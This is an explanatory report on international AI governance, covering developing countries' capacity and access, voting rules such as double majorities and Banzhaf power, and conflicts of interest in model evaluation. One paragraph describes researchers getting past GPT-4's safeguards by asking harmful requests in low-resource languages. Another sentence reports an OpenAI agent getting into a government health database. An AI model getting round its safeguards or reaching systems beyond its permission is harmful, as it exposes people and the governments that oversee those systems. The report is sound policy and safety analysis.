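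A delegation's influence also depends on whether it can stay until the end of a meeting. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a session in Interlaken, Switzerland, ran two days late in March 2023. Some delegates from developing countries had already left, while larger delegations could keep people in the room for the final compromises.

Developing countries have also been underrepresented in standards bodies. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards, which countries can rely on in trade disputes. For their 1993 report *Cracking the Codex*, British food campaigners counted more than 2,500 people at its meetings between 1989 and 1991. Only 7 percent came from Africa and 10 percent from Latin America, while over 60 percent came from Europe and North America.

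The UN's food and health agencies created a fund in 2003 to help delegates from poorer countries attend meetings. Its successor, which started in 2016, focuses on building expertise in those countries, because a delegate who arrives without data or a national position can do little except listen. International AI bodies could learn from this, since training people to judge a safety test would be much harder than paying for their travel.

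Poorer countries could also share specialists. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, set up in 2001, gives developing countries free or cheap legal help in trade disputes, so a country like Bangladesh doesn't need a permanent team of trade litigators. A similar centre for AI could employ evaluators and send them to any member that needed to check a developer's claims.

#### Models and computing power

Evaluators need access to a model and computers to test it on. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. A government without one can rent computing power abroad, but it then depends on a foreign company and the laws of that company's home country. It also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. If the UK's AI Security Institute reports that a model is safe, a health ministry in Malawi may have to accept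 this without checking it.

Countries can contribute without training frontier models. In November 2026 the UN Panel published a brief on building AI capacity, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The Panel found that expertise, relevant data and effective institutions matter as well as computing power. It also found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them.

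In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to help with 79 percent of a set of harmful requests by trying several less common languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In English, they succeeded with less than 1 percent. Newer models have better protections, but someone still has to test them in each language, and developers have few Zulu speakers on their staff. South Africa could therefore give an international testing body evidence that developers lack. Building a test set with native speakers would also cost far less than a data centre.

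#### Bargaining together

The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, shows how weak countries can gain influence by negotiating as a bloc. Its 39 members share advisers and drafts, and divide up meetings that none of them could cover alone. For years the alliance argued that two degrees of warming was too much for low-lying islands. The 2015 Paris Agreement committed countries to try to keep warming to 1.5 degrees, a goal many larger countries had resisted.

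The alliance changed the text of a treaty, but it could not make China or the United States cut emissions fast enough to meet the goal. A bloc of small states could similarly win strict wording on AI, only for the states that host developers to ignore it.

Winning a vote has the same limits. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU. More states opposed it or abstained than voted for it. The resolution would confirm that the UN has a role in convening talks on civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International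 Cooperation reports.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

A bloc also needs a common position, and developing countries don't have one on AI. The table lists some positions that governments took at the UN in September 2026, as collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). The last column is an inference, since most speakers did not describe an institution in detail.

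| Government | Position | Kind of institution it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules | One open to all, with a real role in drafting |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought, but must not let a few countries or companies control access | One that combines limits with guaranteed access |
| Nigeria | Fear should not decide the country's technological future | One that puts development first |
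| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models and decide how to use them | One that leaves most choices to governments |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate in advance | One with few powers, or none |
| Türkiye | The world needs a UN convention on AI | A treaty organisation |

Barbados and Argentina are both outside the small group of countries that lead in AI, but they want almost opposite things. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados objected to rules that other people had written, while President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to having the rules at all and promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents, as well as tax incentives. An institution that gave both countries an equal say would have trouble satisfying both.

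Nigeria's position resembles Argentina's more in tone than in substance. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but wanted equal attention to its uses in health care, education and farming. He also said AI could improve governance, whereas Milei was mainly worried about what governments would do with power over AI.

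India can ask for things that most developing countries can't, because it has a large software industry and enough engineers to train its own models. A right to build a national model would be of little use to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. India has promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the global South, but a country that used Indian models would still depend on another country.

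Other governments asked for a better share of the benefits. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their minerals. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power, but more with battery makers than with AI developers. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

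These governments agree most on the demand for help with building capacity. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue, and governments ranked capacity-building first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Most other groups, including civil society and academics, put safety first. People who send submissions to the UN aren't a representative sample, but the difference is a reason not to assume that governments share their citizens' priorities.

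### Is safety a form of gatekeeping?

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the most developed argument about access when he spoke to the Security Council on 23 September about *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. He said that if a few countries set the pace and restrictions held the others back, existing divides would get worse and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also wanted humans to keep control of AI and set limits on its future capabilities, so he did not oppose safety rules in general.

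Dar's argument covers both limits on training and limits on access, which governments could adopt separately. A limit on training would bind developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Pakistan has no frontier developer, so it would lose little at first and might gain time to catch up. A limit on access, such as a ban on chip exports, lets those already ahead continue and holds back everyone else.

Governments have found access limits easier to adopt. The United States restricts chip exports, and its June 2026 order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models but did not limit the training of later ones. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that such technology controls make countries less able and less willing to take part in global safety work. The paper's contributors included people from Alibaba and Tencent, whose access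 to chips the United States restricts.

Training limits could also become unfair over time. If the leading states banned any model more powerful than the ones their companies already had, those companies could keep selling what they had built. But a Pakistani developer that reached the same level five years later might need permission from its competitors' governments to go further.

#### The nuclear bargain

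Governments faced a similar problem when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI committed all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

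Nuclear restraint has worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Smaller states benefited too, since most could never have afforded a nuclear arms race with their neighbours.

The other promises have been kept less reliably. More than half a century later, all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The IAEA helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, but it pays for this mostly from voluntary contributions, while compulsory dues cover most of the cost of inspections. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members decide among themselves what they may sell and to whom.

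That group's treatment of India and Pakistan helps explain why Pakistan would worry about gatekeeping. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither has joined the NPT. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology anyway. India had made some promises in return, such as opening its civilian reactors to inspection, but Pakistan never got a similar exemption. Access depended partly on whether the United States wanted the country as a partner.

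An AI version of the bargain would need firmer promises about access. A country might agree to protect model weights from theft and to license large training runs, and in return it could receive computing power, tested models and a say in setting the limits. Most developing countries would have little bargaining power, because they would be giving up frontier models that they could not have built anyway. West Germany and Sweden had more to offer in the 1960s, since both could have built nuclear weapons.

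Access to AI is also easier to take away than a reactor. A nuclear power station stays in the country where a foreign supplier built it, even if fuel deliveries stop, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. At the Global Dialogue, Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Brookings. A treaty could put this into practice by requiring suppliers to give several months' notice before cutting off a hospital or a power company. The American government might not accept such a rule, since it would have prevented the June order from working as it did.

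#### Who needs the protection

People who favour limits on access reply that the countries asking for it are often the ones an AI accident would hurt most. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its finance ministry and other public bodies with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Rich countries suffer such attacks too, but they usually have more specialists and more money for repairs. If a frontier model made these attacks cheaper, small states would probably feel the effects sooner.

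Developing and smaller states also can't protect themselves by staying out of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has a large cybersecurity agency and helped to found the evaluation network, and a government with neither advantage might never have found out.

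This is a good reason to limit dangerous models, and Pakistan has not rejected it. However, it does little to justify letting a few governments set the limits alone, because their testers might approve a model that is safe in English but would help someone plan an attack when asked in Bengali.

Safety and access sometimes conflict, particularly over models with downloadable weights. These models are the easiest for a poor country to adapt, and no foreign government can switch them off, but they are also the hardest to recall if someone discovers that they can help design a weapon. A university in Lagos and a biosecurity official in Geneva could reasonably disagree about whether to release one. Giving Nigeria a seat would not settle the question, but it would make it harder to ignore what the university would lose if the model were withheld.

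### Money for building capacity

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he gave a target of $3 billion. Divided equally among the 118 countries from the 2024 count, that would be about $25 million each, which could pay for a lot of skills training but not for a frontier model.

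The fund was still a proposal in late September. In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, had used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to ask governments to establish it. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of Congo supported the idea again at the General Assembly two months later. Contributions would be voluntary, so the fund would depend on donors, several of which would rather choose their own projects and partners.

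One smaller effort, a UN-backed network of AI training centres, opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India and the African Union. It plans to offer courses and wider access to open data and computing power, according to Fudan University, whose centre helped set it up. The network can share its members' resources, but it is not a substitute for a fund.

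Africa has a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched with partners in February 2026. Their officials met in Abidjan in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Even if it succeeds, it will not help developing and small states elsewhere, such as Bangladesh and Barbados.

Who receives the money will matter as much as the amount. Indra Overland and colleagues studied funding for climate research on Africa between 1990 and 2020 and found that 78 percent of it went to institutions in Europe and North America, and less than 15 percent to African institutions. An AI fund could repeat this pattern by paying American consultants to write strategies for African ministries, which would leave the ministries without anyone able to defend those strategies in a negotiation.

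Expertise for negotiations would be relatively cheap. Five evaluators in each of the 118 countries, at $100,000 each, would cost $59 million a year, or about 2 percent of Guterres's target. Keeping them would be harder, because anyone able to test a frontier model could earn several times as much working for a developer.

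## Which voting rules would represent states fairly?

No voting rule can satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness. If each state gets one vote, people in small states have far more influence than people in large ones. When votes are weighted by population, a majority can outvote the few states that would have to carry out a decision about AI. For a body with real powers, the best compromise is probably a *double majority*, which requires separate majorities in two groups of states. Its main weakness is that either group can block any decision.

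### Rival ideas of fairness

International law treats states as equals, so the simplest rule gives each state one vote. This stops large countries from using their size to overrule small ones, but Barbados's vote represents fewer than 300,000 people and India's more than 1.4 billion. Someone who cares more about representing people than governments would allocate votes by population, which would give India and China together about 35 percent of the votes.

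Another view is that the people a decision affects should have a say in it. This seems to suit AI, since a model can harm a hospital in a country that had no part in building or selling the model. But it is hard to know who a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, this principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

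States that fund an organisation often want more votes than other members, who could otherwise decide how to spend the funders' money. States with the most advanced technology make a similar claim because of their expertise and because they would have to enforce the rules. In AI, strict rules would also restrict those states most.

The table compares three of these principles. Its example of allocating votes by contribution is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

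| State | Share with equal votes (193 states) | Share of world population | Share of IMF votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 16.5% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 2.6% |
| Ethiopia | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.09% |
| Barbados | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.05% |

The United States does best when votes are weighted by money, India and Ethiopia when votes are weighted by population, and Barbados when every state has an equal vote. If votes were weighted by capability in frontier AI, the United States would have a very large share and the other three almost none.

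A voting rule also has to keep states in the organisation. The leading AI states may leave, or never join, if others can outvote them on matters they care about. Most other states may lose interest if their votes never change the result. A rule that prevents one of these failures often makes the other more likely.

### One state, one vote

In the UN General Assembly, the 97 least populous members are a majority but have less than 5 percent of the world's people. Powerful states can usually accept this because most of the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, but they would be much less willing to accept it in a body that could stop an AI training run.

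The UN budget, which members do have to pay, gives some idea of how they would react. In 1985 the United States paid a quarter of the regular budget and had one vote out of 159. Congress passed a law to cut the American share to 20 percent unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to their payments. The UN refused to change the votes, but in December 1986 the Assembly agreed that the committee reviewing the budget would work by consensus, so the United States got most of what it wanted without having to leave.

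### Consensus

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects. Leading states have little reason to leave, since nobody can outvote them. Small states have the same right to object, at least in principle.

The UN climate talks work by consensus because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (Sarfraz, 2026) describes how countries can negotiate for years before one or a few governments block an agreement. This happened again in November 2026 at the COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey. The EU and others insisted on keeping a reference to fossil fuels in the final text, while Saudi Arabia said that "these words must be out", according to Australia's climate minister, quoted in *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026). The secretary general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, replied that oil producers had been willing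 to accept the text, which shows how each side can blame the other when either can block a deal.

Small states disagree about whether consensus protects them. The Marshall Islands' lead negotiator was content to walk away from the Antalya text because it also promoted carbon capture. Tuvalu, another Pacific island state, wanted the conference to consider voting when talks deadlock. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have been proposing voting since 2011, but governments shelved their proposal again on 9 November, as Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need*.

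An objection also counts for more when a powerful country makes it. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia objected to the final agreements, but the Mexican chair declared consensus anyway. A chair would probably not do that to the United States.

Consensus is therefore good at keeping the leading states involved, but it can push the majority to negotiate elsewhere. Some governments already discuss fossil fuels outside the UN talks, as they did in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. They can agree on more there, but the countries that objected don't have to follow those agreements.

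### The IMF's weighted votes

Each IMF member has a *quota*, the amount it must contribute. It gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota (the SDR is the IMF's unit of account, worth somewhat more than a dollar). Each member also gets an equal share of the *basic votes*, which make up 5.502 percent of all votes (IMF 2010).

Ethiopia has 4,459 votes in the IMF, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026). Its quota of 300.7 million SDRs provides 3,007 of them, and the rest are basic votes. The United States had 831,401 votes, or 16.50 percent of the total, in a 2024 copy of the IMF voting table. The United States has about two and a half times as many people as Ethiopia and 186 times as many votes.

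At the IMF, loans and many other matters need only a simple majority of the votes, while major decisions need 70 or 85 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The members other than the United States together hold 83.5 percent, so no decision that needs 85 percent can pass without US support.

A recent attempt to give the IMF more money shows how a few large members can delay a decision that most members support. In December 2023 members with 92.86 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). The increase could take effect only after members with 85 percent of quotas had consented individually. By 29 October 2025, 132 of the 191 members had consented, but they held only 72.78 percent of quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The American administration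 still needed approval from Congress. In May 2026 the IMF's board extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

Vote weights can also become outdated. In 2017, Japan had 6.16 percent of the votes in the IMF and China had 6.09 percent (IMF, *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power*, 2017). These shares have hardly changed since, although China's economy is now more than four times the size of Japan's. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect people to see the next review, in 2028, as illegitimate if it leaves vote shares unchanged. They also note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

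In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published principles for reforming quotas to better reflect members' positions in the world economy while protecting the shares of the poorest. If China gains and the poorest lose nothing, the losses must fall on richer or middle-income members. The United States would lose its veto if its voting share fell below 15 percent, so it has a strong reason to avoid losing share.

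Dissatisfied members have mostly stayed in the IMF because they may need its loans. But in 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up their own development bank, in which the five founders have equal votes. An AI body would give members less reason to stay, unless it offered computing power or access to models that they could not easily get elsewhere.

### Why votes are not the same as power

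A state's influence depends on how often its votes turn a losing proposal into a winning one, so a state with twice as many votes as another does not necessarily have twice as much influence. The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure this influence in 1965.

In this example, four blocs, A, B, C and D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The table lists every winning combination. A bloc is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without its votes.

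| Blocs in favour | Votes | Decisive if 51 needed | Decisive if 85 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | Proposal fails |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Proposal fails |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B | Proposal fails |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C | Proposal fails |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Proposal fails |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None | A, B, C |

With 51 votes needed, there are 12 decisive positions. A has five of them, B and C have three each, and D has one. These shares (5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12) are the blocs' *Banzhaf indices*. C has the same power as B with only two-thirds as many votes, and D has a tenth of the votes but only a twelfth of the power.

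If a proposal needs 85 votes, A, B and C each have a third of the power, because each can block any proposal. D has none, because a proposal passes whenever the other three all vote yes and fails otherwise. The high threshold also makes it harder to pass proposals. Of the 16 ways the four blocs can vote, seven pass a proposal that needs 51 votes, but only two pass one that needs 85.

From 1958 to 1972, the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise the total from 11 to 12. Luxembourg was overrepresented for its population but had no power over these proposals.

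The index treats all combinations of blocs as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. Suppose A and B are rivals that never support the same proposal. With 51 votes needed, the only winning combinations left are A and C; A, C and D; and B, C and D. C is decisive in all three, so with 20 votes it would have more power than either A or B, which are both larger. A group of middle-sized states could be in this position between the United States and China, if both countries accepted a rule under which they could lose.

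The same mathematics supports a compromise between giving every state equal power and giving states power in proportion to their populations. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose showed that one person's chance of deciding a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the population. People everywhere would therefore have equal influence if each country's voting power rose with the square root of its population. India has about 5,200 times as many people as Barbados, so it would have about 72 times as much power. Penrose's result assumes that people vote independently of each other, but in practice they don't, and it doesn't account for money or technology.

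### Reserved seats on the IAEA Board

The IAEA gives technically advanced states secure seats instead of extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, and they get their seats in two ways:

- Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology worldwide. It adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. In practice this has produced 13 seats.
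- All the IAEA's member states, meeting in the General Conference, elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats divided among the regions.

Every Board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, while the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds. If all 35 vote, the 22 elected members can pass an ordinary decision against every designated member, but they would need two more votes to pass the budget. The leading states can be outvoted even on serious matters. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, and China and Russia were among the three that voted against.

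This system avoids both failures fairly well. The leading nuclear states always take part in discussions, and other states have enough votes to affect decisions. But it has worked in an organisation that can do little more than report a violation to the UN Security Council, where five of those leading states have a veto.

Choosing the most advanced states is also a political decision. In 1977 the IAEA's Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid. For AI, members would have to agree on whether "advanced" meant having developers, chips or researchers. The Gulf states would do well if data centres counted, while Canada might prefer to count researchers. Changing the seats later could be hard. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified the change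 for it to take effect.

### WAICO's two-thirds rule

WAICO combines consensus with equal votes. Under Article 7 of its founding agreement, as Magliveras describes it, the Council can decide only if at least two-thirds of all members attend (the *quorum*). It must try for consensus first. If it can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

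The table shows what this requires, with fractions rounded up. The three membership sizes are the minimum needed to start the organisation, the number of first-day signatories and the total number of founding members.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

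So 18 members could carry a decision in an organisation of 38, which is fewer than half.

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 of 29 members could carry a decision, and that one of three could. Neither figure is right if everyone present votes, because 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent and one out of two is only half.

Both figures become possible if a member abstains. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members that vote yes or no, so 79 votes were enough to approve the draft AI resolution in November 2026, although 104 states opposed it or abstained. If WAICO uses the phrase in the same way, a member that abstains counts towards the quorum but not towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds majority. If 20 members are present and one abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. If only two are present and one abstains, the other member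 can decide the vote alone.

Further abstentions would lower the number of votes needed again. If 26 of 38 members attended and 11 abstained, ten votes would carry a decision for the whole organisation. Once it exists, the Council could clarify in its rules of procedure how abstentions count. Also requiring support from more than half of all members, or at least 20 of 38, would be a stronger protection.

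Members that dislike a proposal can also stay away to prevent a quorum. In an organisation of 38, any 13 members can do this. The same 13 could instead defeat the proposal by attending and voting no, even if everyone else supported it.

Someone must also decide when efforts to reach consensus are exhausted. This will probably be the Council's chair, whom the members elect with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". According to Magliveras, the agreement gives no details of the chair's powers. The chair could let a minority's objections delay a vote for months, or call one the same afternoon they are raised.

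China has one vote, like every other member, so the others could outvote it. As long as WAICO has only three members, two votes would be enough. China can probably accept this because WAICO's listed functions are all forms of cooperation and many members will want Chinese technology. Accepting a single vote would be a much bigger concession if the Council could order a Chinese developer to stop training a model.

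### The case for a double majority

Under a double majority, a proposal needs enough support in each of two groups, or by each of two measures. For example, amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need three-fifths of the members and 85 percent of the votes (IMF, *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*, 2017). Two environmental funds use more balanced versions.

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each group. When all 14 vote, a decision needs at least ten votes, with at least four from each group, so the seven developed countries can't pass one with the support of only three developing countries.

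The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. If its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs votes representing 60 percent of participating countries (112 of 186) and 60 percent of total contributions. This means neither donors nor recipients can approve spending alone.

An AI body could require each decision to win a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of all other members. If the host states wanted to approve a model that most other members thought unsafe, they would have to persuade some of those members. The other members could not impose a ban that the host states would refuse to enforce. Both groups would have a reason to stay, and the body would not have to decide how many votes Ethiopia should have compared with the United States.

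The history of the Montreal Protocol gives this argument some support. Under the original 1987 rule, tighter limits needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the big users, mostly rich countries, a veto. In 1990 governments agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, and created the Multilateral Fund. China joined the next year and India the year after. Both had been holding out for financial help, so the money probably mattered more than the voting rule.

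The International Seabed Authority is a less encouraging example. In 1994 governments rewrote its rules, largely to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries. They divided part of its council into groups, such as major consumers of the minerals and investors in mining, and let a majority in any of these groups block a decision. They also guaranteed a seat for the world's largest economy, but the United States still has not joined.

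#### Who belongs in each group

The effect of a double majority for AI would depend heavily on which states counted as hosts. If only the United States and China did, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would have a veto. If a looser definition added France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, those three could outvote the United States and China. The definition could matter more than the percentages, and the two leading states would probably insist on a narrow one.

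Measuring one majority by computing power would be worse for China. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data and China about 15 percent. With a 60 percent threshold, the United States could meet this half of the test alone, and China's 15 percent, like D's ten votes, could never affect whether it was met.

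#### Deadlock

One objection to a double majority is that it gives a proposal two ways to fail. Both environmental funds have worked by consensus in practice, but they hand out money, so most members gain from a deal. Rules on frontier models, by contrast, would heavily burden a few states and companies. A divided council could easily still be arguing about one model when its successor came out.

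The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens in the meantime. If developers may release a model unless the council objects, a deadlock helps the developers and their home states. If they need the council's approval first, it helps whoever wants to delay, including a country that mainly wants to hold back a rival's companies.

For urgent cases, members could let decisions take effect unless they are voted down. WTO rulings on trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. An AI body could let its technical staff order a 30-day pause on a dangerous model, which would continue unless majorities in both groups voted to end it. A longer restriction would need majorities in favour. Host states would give up some control for a month and would have to trust the staff not to misuse this power.

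They might also find another way to block the system. The WTO still needed ordinary consensus to appoint its appeal judges, and the United States refused to agree to new ones. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear a case, so a government that loses a dispute can appeal and leave it unresolved. An AI council would need to protect its budget and senior appointments from the same tactic, perhaps by keeping officials in their posts until members agreed on replacements.

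## How do conflicts of interest arise when AI developers fund, staff or inform an institution?

A conflict of interest arises when the people who judge a developer depend on it for money, jobs or information, or have let it help write the rules they apply. All these kinds of ties already exist in AI governance, but there is much less evidence that they have changed an official decision.

### Conflict, bias and capture

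Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI for a government testing institute and keeps $2 million of OpenAI shares. She has a conflict of interest from her first day, even if she never thinks about the shares. She is biased if she passes a borderline OpenAI model but would have failed a Google model with the same results. The institute is captured if most of her colleagues show the same kind of bias year after year, so that it regularly serves the companies it tests.

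| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The engineer has a conflict of interest | Her shareholding |
| She is biased | She treats similar results differently depending on the company |
| Developers have captured the institute | Its decisions favour developers for years, in ways that its test results don't justify |

Anyone with access to an evaluator's financial records could quickly establish whether she has a conflict of interest. Bias is much harder to prove, because honest evaluators can disagree about a borderline model. An institute's agreement with a developer also proves little, since honest and biased evaluators would both pass a safe model.

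People can favour an industry without having a financial stake in it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls it *cultural capture* when regulators come to see problems the way the people around them do. Many AI evaluators studied or worked with the people whose models they now test, so the engineer's view of OpenAI might not change much if she sold her shares.

### Money

A developer that pays for a test, a research fund or a non-profit can influence it without asking for anything. Staff whose salaries depend on the developer's money may avoid projects that would put the next grant at risk. This kind of influence is harder to document than contract terms because nobody writes it down.

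In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. OpenAI had paid for the test and had most of the problems and answers, but Epoch disclosed the funding only after the o3 announcement. The contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

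Epoch said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the test problems, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems, a lower score than OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and the set of problems had changed. But OpenAI controlled when the public learned that it had funded the test, which is documented influence even if both scores were reported honestly.

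Public institutes have financial ties to developers too. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on keeping AI under human control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among its backers, and OpenAI pledged £5.6 million in February 2026. The money pays researchers, not the institute's testers, but the institute now runs a joint project with companies whose models it tests, and which could withdraw if the institute offended them. That gives the companies an opportunity for influence, though there is no evidence that it has affected a test.

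Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses and test their safeguards. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it set up a group to sell services based on Claude, Anthropic's main model family. A critical report by Accenture's evaluators could therefore reduce the company's own sales.

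Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A month after announcing its partnership with Accenture, it set out its own standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a large business built on Claude, so it seems unlikely to meet that standard fully, though it is big enough to survive losing the work.

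Company money can also reach international bodies through non-profits. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and corporate members have helped to fund it. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, co-led the work on safe AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), which she wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, calls for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any new system is released. Such tests would restrict the companies that founded her organisation, so she was clearly not just opposing regulation on their behalf. But several of those companies now ask for testing themselves, which makes her position weak evidence for or against their influence on her.

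The UN Panel has donors of its own, and WAICO's agreement lets its Council accept contributions from companies.

### People

The UK's AI Security Institute has hired staff from leading developers, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Officials also leave government to work for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements in August 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The British watchdog on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. He said he would give the pay to charity.

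There is no sign that either of them favoured Anthropic while in office. Kelly's institute, for example, signed the same kind of agreement with OpenAI. But the hope of a future job can influence an official years before anyone makes an offer, and it leaves no written record. A list of former officials on developers' payrolls therefore shows how many had an opportunity to favour a future employer, but not how many did so.

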